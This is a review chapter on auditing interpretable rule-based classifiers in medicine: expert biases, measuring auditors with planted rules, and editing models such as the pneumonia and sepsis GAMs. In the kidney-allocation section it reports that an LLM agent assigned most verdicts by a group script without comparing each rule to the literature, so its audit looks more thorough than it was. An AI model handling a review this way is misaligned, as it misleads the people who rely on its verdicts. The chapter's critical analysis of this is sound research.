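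The fourth bias is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. About 70% of participants in one study wrongly thought that R appears more often as the first letter of English words than as the third, because words that begin with R are easier to think of. A doctor may likewise overestimate how often a rare complication occurs if it once killed one of her patients.

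Experts who judge a rule from memory can also reverse a conditional probability. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients die, and 600 of the dead (60%) are over 75. A doctor who recalls the deaths she has seen will remember mostly old people. But if 4,000 of the 10,000 patients are over 75, only 15% of those older patients die, which is the percentage a rule gives. Kliegr and colleagues describe an experiment in which about half the participants mostly answered with the reversed probability. This might partly explain why the intensive-care clinicians overrated old age, although the study of those clinicians didn't test it.

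Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun (2025) argue in *Augmenting Intelligence* that experts recall unusual cases too easily and therefore write needlessly complicated "anxiety rules" for them. Their classifier predicts which customers will leave a company and why. A version that combined four hand-written rules with automatically learned ones got both the outcome and the reason right for 94.0% of customers. A version with all eight hand-written rules and no learned ones scored 92.9%. The difference is about 22 of 2,000 customers, and the two versions had different lists of possible reasons, so their tasks may not have been equally hard. The experiment also didn't test anyone's memory. It suggests that some expert rules add little accuracy, but such rules can still be correct and worth keeping, as a hospital's rule about a rare drug reaction would be.

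### How an auditor's bias reaches the classifier

An auditor who misjudges risks at random will approve some bad rules and reject some good ones. A consistent bias is worse, because the classifier may end up with the same bias. Telukunta and Nadendla (2022), in *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback*, show this with a simple model of how people audit predictions. They assume that the auditor privately judges each case and then compares that judgement with the classifier's output:

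verdict = "unfair" if |classifier's score − auditor's score| ≥ ε, otherwise "fair"

Here ε is the difference that the auditor tolerates. Suppose two defendants have nearly identical records, but the auditor would give one a risk of 0.60 and the other 0.30. With ε = 0.05, a classifier can only pass if its scores are less than 0.05 away from the auditor's. Its scores for the two defendants must then differ by more than

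0.30 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.20

A classifier that treated the two alike would fail the audit. Conversely, if the auditor treats similar people similarly, any classifier that passes must do so too, within a slightly wider margin.

Telukunta and Nadendla model verdicts on individual predictions, and they used 400 people's answers about COMPAS scores to test whether algorithms could learn such verdicts. The same reasoning applies to rules if an auditor approves a rule when its risk is close to her own estimate. It applies much less if she looks for the cause of each difference before deciding, because she may discover that her own estimate was wrong.

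### Finding a fault that nobody has pointed out

An audit is most valuable when it finds a fault the developers don't know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal such faults. They put misleading signals, such as a blurred background, into training data and confirmed that the trained models relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the parts of the input that most affected a prediction. Concept activation measures how strongly a model responds to a chosen concept, and training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

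None of the three methods worked well when the user didn't already know which signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, like the blur. Feature attribution also sometimes pointed to a misleading signal in a model that didn't use it.

Decision rules should make it easier than the other explanations do to see which inputs a classifier uses. If a table has a column for background blur and a rule uses it, the auditor will see the word "blur" and can ask what it has to do with the diagnosis. With the other explanations, she might have to infer that the classifier uses blur from highlighted patches of an image. But a rule can name only recorded inputs. The intensive-care rules that depended on intubation mentioned only oxygen and coma scores, so their auditors were in much the same position as a user who doesn't know about the blur.

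In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists who used two explanation tools to look for common problems in data and models. One tool draws a separate curve for each input, as in the 2015 pneumonia model. The other, SHAP, divides a prediction into contributions from each input. They observed eleven data scientists at work and surveyed 197. According to a class summary by Jude (2020), the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much.

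The warning probably applies to rules too, since a tidy list can look as authoritative as a tidy chart. But a cardiologist would notice different faults than a data scientist would, so the details may not apply.

### What experts say and what they do

A radiologist judging a classifier's rule will probably compare it with the rules she would teach a student, but she may not follow exactly those rules when she reads a mammogram. In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025) describe expert judgement as partly intuitive and hard to put into words. Kovalerchuk has worked on this problem since the 1990s, partly through breast cancer diagnosis. In one of these studies, Vityaev, Kovalerchuk and colleagues (2011) tested a rule-learning method by having it approximate an expert's diagnostic model.

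Kovalerchuk and Fegley ask experts to decide about combinations of features instead of asking them for their rules. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give over a million, so they reduce the number of questions by assuming that the decision is monotone. This means that changing a feature in one direction can never push the decision in the other.

Suppose a radiologist considers three features: an irregular shape, suspicious calcium deposits, and growth since the last examination. Each feature makes cancer more likely. If she would order a biopsy because of growth alone, she must also order one for growth with an irregular shape, growth with calcium deposits, and all three together, so one answer settles four of the eight combinations.

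An auditor's answers about cases may reveal a rule that she follows but leaves out when she states her rules. Suppose the radiologist says she orders a biopsy only if a mass has both an irregular shape and calcium deposits. If a classifier's rule is to order a biopsy when a mass has grown since the last examination, she might reject it for not matching her own rule, even though her answers about cases would show that she follows it herself. Her practice may be better than her stated rule or just a bad habit, and only the patients' later diagnoses can show which.

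Monotonicity doesn't hold for every input. A heart rate can be dangerously low as well as dangerously high, so a rising heart rate first reduces the risk and then increases it. Kovalerchuk and Fegley limit their method to decisions where monotonicity is plausible and try to reword inputs that don't fit it. For example, "heart rate" could become "distance from a normal heart rate".

Rules that experts state can still be useful, even if incomplete. *Integrating machine learning and physician knowledge to improve the accuracy* (2011) describes a classifier that predicts whether a needle biopsy has missed a breast cancer. Specialist radiologists supplied rules to guide the learning algorithm, and combining their rules with learned ones seemed to improve its predictions. Of 890 biopsies with benign results, a panel considered 94 uncertain, and surgery revealed cancer in 15 of those. With only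 15 cancers, a few cases could change the result, but the improvement suggests that the radiologists' rules contained information the algorithm had not found by itself.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A defender of expert review could object that the people who preferred long mushroom rules knew little about mushrooms and could judge a rule only by how it sounded. Intensive-care clinicians, who know their patients, ranked 126 rules well on the whole. A careful procedure can also prevent some of the errors, but the evidence for this is uneven, and Kliegr and colleagues warn that psychologists have studied such remedies much less than the biases.

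Blind assessment has fairly good indirect support. In the film experiment, workers who saw the percentages judged the same rules differently from workers who didn't, so hiding the percentage removes an influence on judgment. People also interpret later information to fit their first impression. In a marketing experiment, 48% of participants said they would buy a product after reading its description first, compared with 22% after seeing its price first. But neither experiment compared auditors who worked blind with auditors who did not. Hiding the percentage also won't stop an auditor from misreading "and" or remembering only her worst cases.

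Using several raters helps if they make different mistakes. If each expert is wrong about 20% of rules, and their errors are independent, the majority of three will be wrong about

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

and the majority of five about 5.8%. If all of them learned the same mistaken belief at medical school, the majority will be wrong just as often as one person. It would therefore be better to choose experts with different training and from different hospitals than to add more colleagues from the same ward. Díaz and Smith cite the ethnographer Diana Forsythe, who watched people build expert systems. She noticed that they treated knowledge as rules that hold everywhere, and so they often consulted only one or a few experts.

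Evidence is mixed on whether writing down reasons reduces bias. Kliegr and colleagues report that people are less put off by unfamiliar information if they expect to justify their decisions to someone. In an experiment modelled on clinical judgement, taking notes on each piece of evidence reduced the effect of its order about as much as having people consider the opposite view, and both worked better than teaching people about the bias. In a test with health information, however, users who marked each document as for or against a claim were still influenced by the order of the documents. Partly shuffling the documents removed the effect. Showing each auditor the rules in a different random order is easy. It won't remove the order effect for any one auditor, but it stops all of them from being influenced in the same direction.

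Providing a comment box also doesn't guarantee that auditors will give reasons. When Fürnkranz and colleagues asked workers to rate the relevance of inputs to mushrooms and traffic accidents, they excluded about two thirds of the workers for writing justifications shorter than eleven characters. Medical specialists would presumably write more at first, but they might stop doing so after judging many rules.

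Clear instructions take little effort to write and seem more effective. In one study, 50% of participants showed a bias towards their own side of an argument. When the instructions told people to look for evidence both for and against the claim, the share fell to 27.5%. A review form could have one line for the best reason to accept the rule and another for the best reason to reject it.

Planted test rules can catch errors that nobody would otherwise notice. Far more workers failed the mushroom quiz with impossible rules than failed the ordinary quiz, so many people who seemed to understand the task probably did not. But the quiz tested reading, and a clinician who reads every rule correctly can still be wrong about the medicine.

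### How to measure an auditor

The most direct way to test an auditor's judgment of rules is to include some rules for which the correct verdict is already known. *Monotonicity and Logical Analysis of Data* proposes a similar test for radiologists, who would work out their own decision functions and compare them with a set of "gold standard" cases.

For an audit of rules, the analyst mixes known good and known bad rules with the real ones. The hit rate is the share of planted bad rules that the auditor calls problematic. The false alarm rate is the share of planted good rules that she calls problematic. Both are necessary, because an auditor who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. In this invented example, two auditors each judge 20 bad and 40 good rules:

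| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rules called problematic | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| Good rules called problematic | 12 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| False alarm rate | 30% | 5% |

Now suppose they review a classifier with 200 rules, of which 20 are bad, and perform as they did in the test:

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules called problematic | 70 | 21 |
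| Of these, really bad | 16 | 12 |
| Bad rules approved | 4 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts | 71% | 91.5% |

B has far more correct verdicts but lets twice as many bad rules through. An auditor who approved all 200 rules without reading them would be right about 90% of them, so the share of correct verdicts is a poor measure when bad rules are rare. If a bad rule could send sick patients home, A is probably the better choice, even though someone will have to recheck 70 rules. If each rejection leads to an expensive investigation and the errors are minor, B may be better.

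In a real audit, nobody knows how many of the rules are bad, but the two rates allow an estimate:

share of bad rules = (share called problematic − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

A calls 35% of the 200 rules problematic, so the estimated share that really are is (0.35 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 10%. Without this correction, a reader of A's report might conclude that a third of the classifier's rules are bad. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in the rates. If A's false alarm rate were actually 25% rather than 30%, the estimate would be 18%.

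Small tests give only rough rates. With 20 bad rules, the 95% interval for A's hit rate runs from about 62% to 98%, and for B's from about 39% to 81%, so the test doesn't prove that A catches more. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus ten percentage points would take about 60 bad rules. At 20 seconds a rule, the extra rules would add only about a quarter of an hour, but with the full verdict form they could add several hours. Analysts can save time by pooling the results of several audits, as long as the auditor and the type of rule stay the same.

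Making good test rules is harder than counting the answers. The planted rules should match the real ones in length, wording and coverage, or the auditor may recognise them. A good rule needs support from outside the audit, such as data from patients at other hospitals and research on causes. The analyst also has to state what the classifier is for, because the right verdict can depend on its purpose, as with the asthma rule. Famous examples like that one make poor tests because many auditors will have heard of them. The results need a separate column for "undecided", because an auditor who leaves every difficult rule undecided has neither caught the fault nor missed it.

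The analyst can also include the same rule twice, far apart and with its conditions reordered. Fürnkranz and colleagues used a similar check in their quiz, where people should have had no preference between two versions that differed only in the order of their conditions. If an auditor approves one version and rejects the other, the analyst knows that at least one verdict is wrong, even without knowing whether the rule is good.

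Hit rates are best reported separately for each kind of fault. The easiest bad rule to make is a true one with its prediction reversed, such as "high urea predicts a lower risk of death", and any doctor should notice it. A rule that is true in the data but depends on an unrecorded treatment is much harder to spot. An auditor who catches all ten reversed rules and two of ten that depend on unrecorded treatments has a hit rate of 60%, but would miss eight out of ten rules of the kind that made the pneumonia model dangerous.

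## Checking rules against published research

Besides consulting medical experts, an auditor can look up whether published studies support a rule, but doing this for a hundred rules is slow. Pollack and colleagues had a language model compare the rules of their kidney model with medical papers.

### What the kidney model predicts

When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available in the United States, national policy ranks the compatible patients, and their transplant teams accept or refuse it in that order. The kidney deteriorates during this process, and in 2023 nearly 30% of recovered kidneys were not transplanted. The organisation placing the kidney can skip ahead and offer it to someone further down the list. This may save the kidney, but it is unfair to the patients who are skipped.

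The classifier predicts whether a team will accept the kidney for one of the first 100 patients on the list. This happened for 65.5% of the test kidneys. Of the kidneys still unplaced after the hundredth patient, 58% were discarded, compared with 20% of all kidneys.

If *p* is the probability of early acceptance, the expected costs are

cost of staying in sequence = 1 − p

cost of leaving the sequence = β × p

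where β is how bad it is to skip patients unnecessarily, compared with keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the sequence. The researchers set β to 0.5. The two costs are then equal at p = 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds, and any kidney with a lower chance of early acceptance should leave the sequence.

The rules come from a decision tree and a random forest. For each rule, the researchers calculated a 99% interval for the acceptance rate, using kidneys that were not used to build the rules. A rule recommends an action only if its interval lies entirely above or entirely below two thirds. After the researchers merged neighbouring tree branches that recommended the same action, 35 tree rules and 78 forest rules remained, for a total of 113.

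The tree and the forest gave the same confident prediction for 17,121 of the 21,574 test kidneys, and only one of them gave a confident prediction for another 3,060. Together, these make up 93.5% of the test kidneys. A person would judge the remaining 1,393, because neither set of rules gave a confident prediction (1,043) or the two contradicted each other (350). The rules may cover a smaller share of new kidneys, since some branches of the tree apply only to kidneys recovered up to 2019.

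### The three outcomes

The auditor was an agent, a program in which a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-6, searches for information and writes code on its own. The researchers asked it to find 10 to 20 papers and use them to give each rule one of three outcomes. It chose 18 research papers, a monitoring report and a clinical guideline.

| Outcome | When it applies | Rules | Test kidneys that match |
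|---|---|---|---|
| Retain the rule | The literature supports the action | 62 | 17,459 |
| Refer it to a physician | The evidence is mixed or insufficient | 43 | 5,802 |
| Consider the opposite action | New research or policy speaks against it | 8 | 921 |

Many kidneys match several rules, so the last column adds up to more than the test set. If the agent's verdicts were right, 81% of all test kidneys would still be eligible for an automatic decision. Kidneys lost their eligibility more often when only the tree or only the forest had been confident (32%) than when both agreed (10%).

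Each of the eight proposed reversals would stop the model from removing a kidney from the sequence. Six concern acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be temporary. The other two concern scarring of the kidney's filters.

### A rule that the agent would reverse

One of the eight rules takes a kidney out of the sequence if it meets three conditions:

- The donor risk index is at most 43.5%, or nobody recorded it. The index runs from 0% to 100%, and lower is better.
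- The donor's last creatinine value is above 3.765 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, so this value means the kidneys were working badly.
- The records do not give lack of oxygen as the cause of death.

In the test data, 222 kidneys match the rule. The interval for early acceptance runs from 16% to 53%, well below two thirds, so the rule describes past practice correctly.

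The agent objects that past practice may be outdated. It cites studies by Caroline Liu and colleagues (2020), Wen and colleagues (2024) and Na and colleagues (2026). According to Pollack and colleagues, these studies suggest that kidneys with acute injury do not necessarily fail sooner after transplantation if they are otherwise healthy. Teams may therefore be refusing good kidneys because of a number that looks alarming.

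The model learns what transplant teams decided, not how well the kidneys would have worked. If teams refuse good kidneys out of habit, test data from the same kind of records contain the same habit. A rule that predicts those refusals then scores well, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

Even if the research is right about these kidneys, they may not belong in the sequence. The other route exists to save usable kidneys that would otherwise go to waste, and that includes good kidneys that most teams refuse. Suppose teams accept 35% of these kidneys early. The study's formula then gives a penalty of 0.65 for keeping one in the sequence and 0.175 for taking it out. Reversing the rule would lower the penalty only if teams first changed their habits so much that early acceptance rose above two thirds. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge, for a similar rule, that early acceptance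 depends on the research holding up and on clinicians acting on it.

The studies also followed kidneys that surgeons had chosen to transplant. Surgeons presumably turned down the worst of the injured ones, so good results among the rest don't show that the refused kidneys would have done equally well. The pneumonia records had a similar gap, because they contained hardly any asthmatic patients who had stayed at home.

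The condition about oxygen is also puzzling. Pollack and colleagues count it as an advantage that the donor did not die from lack of oxygen. But another of the eight rules covers kidneys with the same risk index and creatinine from donors who did die from lack of oxygen and were about 40 or older. Its published interval implies that teams accepted 46 of these 86 kidneys early, or 53%, which is higher than the model's estimate for kidneys from donors who died of other causes. One possible reason is that lack of oxygen explains the high creatinine, since it can injure the kidneys temporarily, whereas a surgeon might otherwise suspect long-standing disease. A transplant surgeon could probably say immediately whether teams think this way, but the study's explanation of the reversal doesn't include this possibility.

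This second rule is also borderline. If teams had accepted one more of the 86 kidneys, its interval would have included two thirds and the rule would have recommended nothing.

### How far to trust the agent's verdicts

The researchers told the agent to prioritize rules that take kidneys out of the sequence because of creatinine. Six of the agent's eight reversals involve such rules. These may be the weakest rules, or the agent may have looked hardest for evidence against them. Repeating the audit without that instruction would help show which explanation is right, but the researchers report only one audit.

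According to the appendix, the researchers did not specify which topics, search terms and kinds of study to use, or how to grade the evidence. The agent chose its own papers and criteria, and its instructions encouraged it to be permissive about both keeping and reversing rules. Pollack and colleagues call the search exploratory and leave clinical validation to future work. No panel of clinicians checked the verdicts, so it is not known how often doctors would agree with them.

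The appendix also shows that the agent did not weigh most rules individually. It wrote specific reasons for the eight reversals and several of the referrals, then wrote a script that assigned the other verdicts by group. The script generally passed rules that keep a kidney in the sequence. It generally passed rules that take a kidney out if they required a risk index of at least 78% or severe tissue damage, and otherwise referred them to a physician. The count of 62 retained rules therefore doesn't mean that the agent compared each of them with the literature. An auditor that passes nearly every rule of one type will find few faults in that type, which may be why all eight reversals go in the same direction.

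The two reversals about scarring have weaker support than the others. Both rules take a kidney out of the sequence if more than 10% of its filters are scarred, which treats 11% like 40%. The agent reasonably found this too crude, but the studies it cites covered only kidneys with a risk index above 85%, and these two rules apply to kidneys at or below 60.5%. Pollack and colleagues say that such studies can't validate the threshold here. The agent referred another rule to a physician because it was too general, and by that standard it should have referred these two as well.

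An analyst could use planted rules to measure the agent's hit rate and false alarm rate, just as they could for a human auditor. The test would be easier to run on an agent than on doctors, because an agent can judge hundreds of extra rules without getting tired.

### Language models that review rules during construction

The kidney agent audited finished rules. In two other systems from 2026, a language model takes part while the rules are still being built.

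*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, which builds checklists of up to six rules, each worth one point. A language model proposes rules, and ordinary software discards those that predict poorly on their own (an AUC below 0.60) or nearly duplicate an earlier rule. The language model then reviews each remaining rule for clinical plausibility. It is given the rule and summary statistics but no patient records, and it can only accept or reject the rule.

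A doctor would probably question some of the accepted rules. One checklist predicts which patients with heart failure will die in hospital, and three points mean high risk. It gives a point for a creatinine value between 1.5 and 5.0. A patient whose creatinine rises from 4.9 to 5.1 loses that point and could drop out of the high-risk group, even though their kidneys are working worse. There may be a reason for the upper limit, such as most patients above it already being on dialysis, but the reviewer had no way to ask for that information.

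Another checklist predicts long stays in intensive care and gives a point if the speech part of the coma score is below its maximum of 5. This rule is medically plausible because patients who can't speak normally are often very ill. But the reviewer could not have learned from a rule and a few averages how each of the 208 American hospitals in the data scored patients with breathing tubes.

It is also unclear how much the plausibility review helps, because Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues never tested the system with only that step removed. The full system had an average AUC of 0.71 across eight prediction tasks. When they removed several other parts to see what each contributed, the average fell to between 0.59 and 0.70. In the main experiments, GPT-5 both proposed and reviewed the rules, so it could easily propose a rule based on a mistaken belief and then approve it.

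The researchers consulted 18 clinicians, who compared four of the AgentScore checklists with checklists from an older method. In 85% of the comparisons, the clinicians thought the AgentScore checklist better matched the reasoning in medical guidelines. But they judged whole checklists, and the researchers had told them to assume that both checklists predicted equally well. Nobody measured how often a clinician would have agreed with the language model about whether to accept or reject a single rule.

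In the other system, the language model also revises the rules. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), it writes a small program of if-then rules from two tables. Software fills the first with statistics from the training data. The language model fills the second from a description of the task and the names of the inputs. For each input, it gives the expected link with the outcome, a medical reason, a suggested threshold and its confidence. The medical reasons come from what the model learned in its own training, so a reader has no cited paper to check them against.

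The language model then receives examples of patients whom the program misclassified, including some whom the previous version had classified correctly, and edits the rules. After several rounds, software picks the version with the best results on separate patients. Automatic checks confirm that the program runs, but Xu and colleagues note that the checks don't verify every medical reason.

Medical knowledge is used mainly at the start here, and corrections from the data come afterwards. With the pneumonia records, the first version might correctly say that asthma raises the risk. The errors would then include many asthmatic patients who survived, and the obvious edit would be to remove or reverse that rule. Each revision could make the program more accurate on the records but less safe for deciding whom to admit.

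The second table could help catch this. The language model fills it in without access to the patients' outcomes. An analyst could then compare the table with the final program and send a doctor every input whose effect had changed direction.

### What a literature check can supply

The list of sources is the most useful product of a literature check, because anyone can open a cited study and see which patients it covered. When a doctor relies on experience to reject a rule, a colleague can only agree or disagree. A reader who opened the scarring studies would discover that they were about a different group of kidneys.

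A language model is also fast and cheap. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues estimate that building one checklist takes up to about 220 calls to the model and costs $1.12, or half a cent per call. In the intensive-care study, each clinician cost about 79 cents per rule. A literature search would cost more than a plausibility check, but an analyst could still afford to repeat it whenever the rules or the research changed. A model can also apply a written criterion the same way to the first rule and the last, which a tired panel may not do. But a bad criterion will lead to wrong judgments about every rule it covers.

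Published research helps much less with local practice. One of the eight reversed rules applies only if the donor's state is not recorded as California. Studies of kidney injury can't explain why the state matters, but people who place kidneys in California might know. Also, for 23% of donors, the records show a single early acceptance but not whether it was for the left or right kidney, so the researchers had to infer the outcome from which kidneys were eventually transplanted.

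Other knowledge goes unpublished because professionals find it obvious. Pollack and colleagues mention a rule about donors shorter than 65 centimetres, which they suspect is a proxy for donors under two years old. A search for research on donor height might find nothing useful, but a children's surgeon would immediately recognise that the rule describes babies.

Research on kidneys also cannot settle how many patients it is fair to skip to save one. The model represents that judgement as the number β. If skipping patients unnecessarily counted as much as keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the sequence, β would be 1 and the threshold would fall from two thirds to one half. The intervals of seven of the eight reversed rules include one half, so the model would no longer be confident enough to take most of these kidneys out of the sequence. The agent would then have had little to reverse. The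 people responsible for allocation should therefore settle β, preferably with patients on the waiting list, before anyone audits the rules that depend on it.

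## Correcting the classifier after a verdict

When an auditor calls a rule problematic, the right correction depends on the fault. The developer can delete the rule, shrink its weight, edit it by hand, collect a variable missing from the data, or send the rule's cases to a person.

Deletion is the obvious choice for a rule whose pattern isn't really in the data, but the model still has to predict something for the cases the rule covered. The list that predicts weapons from police stops has the line "stopped outdoors: no weapon". If a developer deleted it, those people would fall through to the last line, and the list would predict a weapon for everyone. In a rule ensemble, deletion shifts the average prediction instead. A rule with a weight of −0.8 that covers 10% of patients lowers the average score by 0.08, so the developer has to subtract 0.08 from the intercept after deleting it. The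 2015 pneumonia model doesn't need this adjustment, because Caruana and colleagues centred every input's contribution on zero.

Shrinking the weight suits a rule that experts doubt but can't refute. But a faulty rule can still lead to the same decision at half its weight. Suppose a hospital admits pneumonia patients whose risk of death is above 10%, which corresponds to a score of about −2.2. Without the asthma rule, one asthmatic patient would have a score of −1.9 (a 13% risk). The rule's weight of −0.8 lowers the score to −2.7 (6%). Halving the weight gives −2.3 (9%), so the hospital still sends the patient home.

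A developer can edit a rule that is mostly right, for example if only a threshold is wrong, but someone has to know what the right version looks like. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the effect of asthma to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, but no one can tell from the records how large the increase should be.

Collecting a missing variable works for a confounder that staff can observe before the model makes its prediction, such as intubation in the adult intensive-care study. It works less well if the variable depends on the decision that the prediction is meant to inform. For example, a pneumonia model could use "treated in intensive care" as an input, but the hospital wants the prediction before it decides on the treatment.

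Sending cases to a person suits rules that remain undecided, as in the kidney study. But a rule that covers 15% of 20,000 patients a year produces 3,000 referrals, which take 500 hours at ten minutes each. Referral also achieves little if the doctor sees only the model's inputs and then follows its score.

### Why deleting an input can leave the fault in place

If a developer deletes an input and retrains the model, other inputs can take over its effect. The pneumonia records list wheezing as well as asthma, and many people who wheeze have asthma. Suppose, for illustration, that a linear model gives asthma a weight of −0.8 because of the better treatment, and wheezing a weight of +0.3 because it is a bad sign. Suppose also that 60% of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 5% of the others. If these are the only two inputs and the developer removes asthma, the new weight of wheezing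 will be

0.3 + (−0.8) × (0.60 − 0.05) = −0.14

The retrained model treats wheezing as a good sign. The fault is now harder to find because asthma no longer appears in the model. It also now affects patients who wheeze for other reasons and never received the special care given to asthmatics.

If the developer instead trains the model with both inputs and then sets the weight of asthma to zero, wheezing keeps its weight of +0.3. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) recommends keeping the suspicious inputs in the model, letting it learn the whole bias, and only then deleting or editing the terms.

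The researchers of the 1990s couldn't do this with their neural networks, which had no separate term for asthma. Caruana and colleagues list some possible repairs. Removing the asthma input would have let the network learn the same pattern from wheezing. Retraining without asthmatic patients would have meant predicting their risk from patients with other conditions. Relabelling every asthmatic as a death would have made the network recommend admission, but the labels would no longer have distinguished needing care from dying. With a visible term, the developer can change the asthma effect directly and see the similar effect of chest pain in the same model.

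Editing a term has a milder form of the same weakness. If two inputs nearly duplicate each other, training may split the effect between them, so setting one term to zero removes only part of it. After the edit, the analyst should therefore compare the predictions for asthmatics with those for otherwise similar patients. Removing the effect of an input such as race this way also requires the developer to train on race first, which the law may not allow.

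### Editing a model with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets people make such edits without writing code. It works on generalized additive models (GAMs), which use a separate curve to score each input and then add up the scores, as the 2015 pneumonia model does. Each curve is made of small steps, so each step amounts to a rule with one condition, such as "if the patient is 87, add this much to the score".

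The editor selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, level it, replace it with a straight line or set it to zero. Another button makes the selected part rise or fall steadily while changing the original curve as little as possible, with more weight given to steps with many patients.

After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, those the edit affects, or a chosen group such as women. It also shows which characteristics are unusually common among the affected patients. The editor can undo any change and write down the reason for it, and must confirm every edit before saving the model.

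Two physicians on the research team used the program. One of them edited a model based on 26,564 children at a large hospital. It predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician made the changes while discussing them with three colleagues on a video call. These are some of the decisions:

| Pattern in the model | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
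| Risk is higher at a body temperature of 96°F than at 95°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F | No physiological explanation |
| Risk dips between 103 and 104°F | Level the dip | Doctors may have delayed treatment to see whether fever medicine worked |
| Risk falls when breathing is extremely slow for the child's age | Level the curve | No physiological explanation |
| Risk falls when blood pressure is extremely low | Raise the risk | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |
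| Risk jumps when blood pressure is extremely high | None | Probably measurement errors, but a false alarm is safer |

The physician smoothed selectively. For children who breathe faster than normal, the physician kept a flat stretch in the curve instead of replacing it with a straight line, because many children in that range have asthma or bronchiolitis, a lung infection, and don't need treatment for sepsis. A data scientist might well have mistaken the flat stretch for noise.

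The edits also depend on value judgments. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had blood pressure in the lowest range, and their readings were probably wrong. The physician still preferred to assign them a high risk. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening the other way, because false alarms do more harm there.

In the second session, a machine-learning researcher edited the pneumonia model together with a physician. They set the effect of asthma to zero, which gives asthmatics an average risk. Wang and colleagues call this a conservative edit, since the true risk may be higher. The pair also removed the drop in risk after age 100. This edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, disproportionately women. The model's accuracy fell by 0.0004 because it now wrongly predicted death for two more of the 5,000 patients.

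Another edit smoothed out a jump of nearly five percentage points in the predicted risk of death between ages 86 and 87. Caruana and colleagues had suggested that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump is an accident of the model, and proposed training on another sample to find out. The edit doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it errs on the safe side by raising the predicted risk for patients just below the jump.

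In both sessions, the sample came from the training data, so the accuracy figures measure how far the edited model departs from past records. They can't be used to tell whether it would be safer for new patients. In the sepsis model, those records contain the decisions the physician wanted to correct.

### When editors disagree

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists, who had all built GAMs at work, to edit a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. In this model, the predicted chance of repayment rises as a person's debt goes from 0% to 3% of income, and falls once the debt exceeds 8%. Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, because people with almost no debt often have little experience with loans.

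The five still disagreed about what to do. Two raised the scores of people with little debt. One of them argued that other inputs already covered experience with credit, and the other didn't want the model to penalize people for having no debt. A third kept the rise and smoothed out small bumps, and a fourth would have asked finance experts first.

Two participants said they had to remove odd patterns from models at work because lenders in the United States must explain refusals to applicants. A participant in health care had been removing inputs whose curves looked wrong, which can let correlated inputs take over their effect.

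One participant thought retraining a model until it learned the expected patterns was more "objective" than changing it by hand. But someone who keeps retraining until the curves look right is also imposing an opinion, and nobody can see afterwards what that opinion changed. Another participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted. Wang and colleagues accept that the program can't prevent harmful or malicious edits. Requiring a second person to approve each edit would help.

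### Changing what a rule triggers

Experts may want to keep a rule but change what happens when it applies. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2024) used symptoms that 214 patients recorded in a smartphone app to try to predict 54 unplanned consultations and hospital stays. A medical expert first wrote down his warning signs, such as strong diarrhoea, or fever with fatigue, joint pain and cough. These signs identified none of the 54 events.

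An algorithm then produced seven rules, and two oncologists on the research team reviewed them. They considered six reasonable and useful but suggested changes to several. One rule raised an alarm for patients with reduced well-being whose diagnosis mentioned a clip marker, which surgeons use to mark the site of a tumour. The oncologists wanted the rule to also require that the patient report nausea, fatigue or pain. For rules about pain and fever, they recommended a CRP blood test to look for an infection. For a rule about loss of appetite during chemotherapy, they suggested treating the symptoms more intensively.

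The blood test is a cheap way to collect a missing variable, because only patients who meet the rule's conditions need it. The test couldn't have come from the algorithm, since the data contained no CRP values.

Trojan and colleagues could test only one of the changes on their data, which was adding a condition to a rule. This raised precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and lowered recall (the share of critical cases that trigger an alarm), as adding a condition usually does.

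The rules needed improvement. On test data they caught 6 of 32 critical diary entries and raised 122 false alarms. The researchers weighted a missed entry ten times as heavily as a false alarm, so the total weighted error was 122 + 26 × 10 = 382. Never raising an alarm would have given 320. The rules do better than that only if a missed entry is weighted more than about 20 times as heavily as a false alarm.

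### Removing disputed rules in children's intensive care

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* has the most complete test of deletion. Its model predicts whether, 12 hours later, doctors will have successfully removed a child's breathing tube, meaning that the child doesn't need it again within 48 hours. The data covered 1,436 intubations in two intensive-care units, divided into 56,378 four-hour periods. The researchers trained the model on 80% of the intubations in one unit, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on the other unit.

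RuleFit kept 46 of 96 candidate rules. Twenty-five clinicians (12 attending physicians, seven physicians in specialist training, four nurses and two respiratory therapists) then assessed the 46 subgroups these rules defined, working blind and taking a median of about 20 minutes. Overall, they agreed with the data, and their average answers accounted for 66% of the variation in success rates between rules.

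As in the adult study, the researchers divided each delta rank by the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers. They then either removed the most disputed rules or kept all 46 and shrank the disputed ones.

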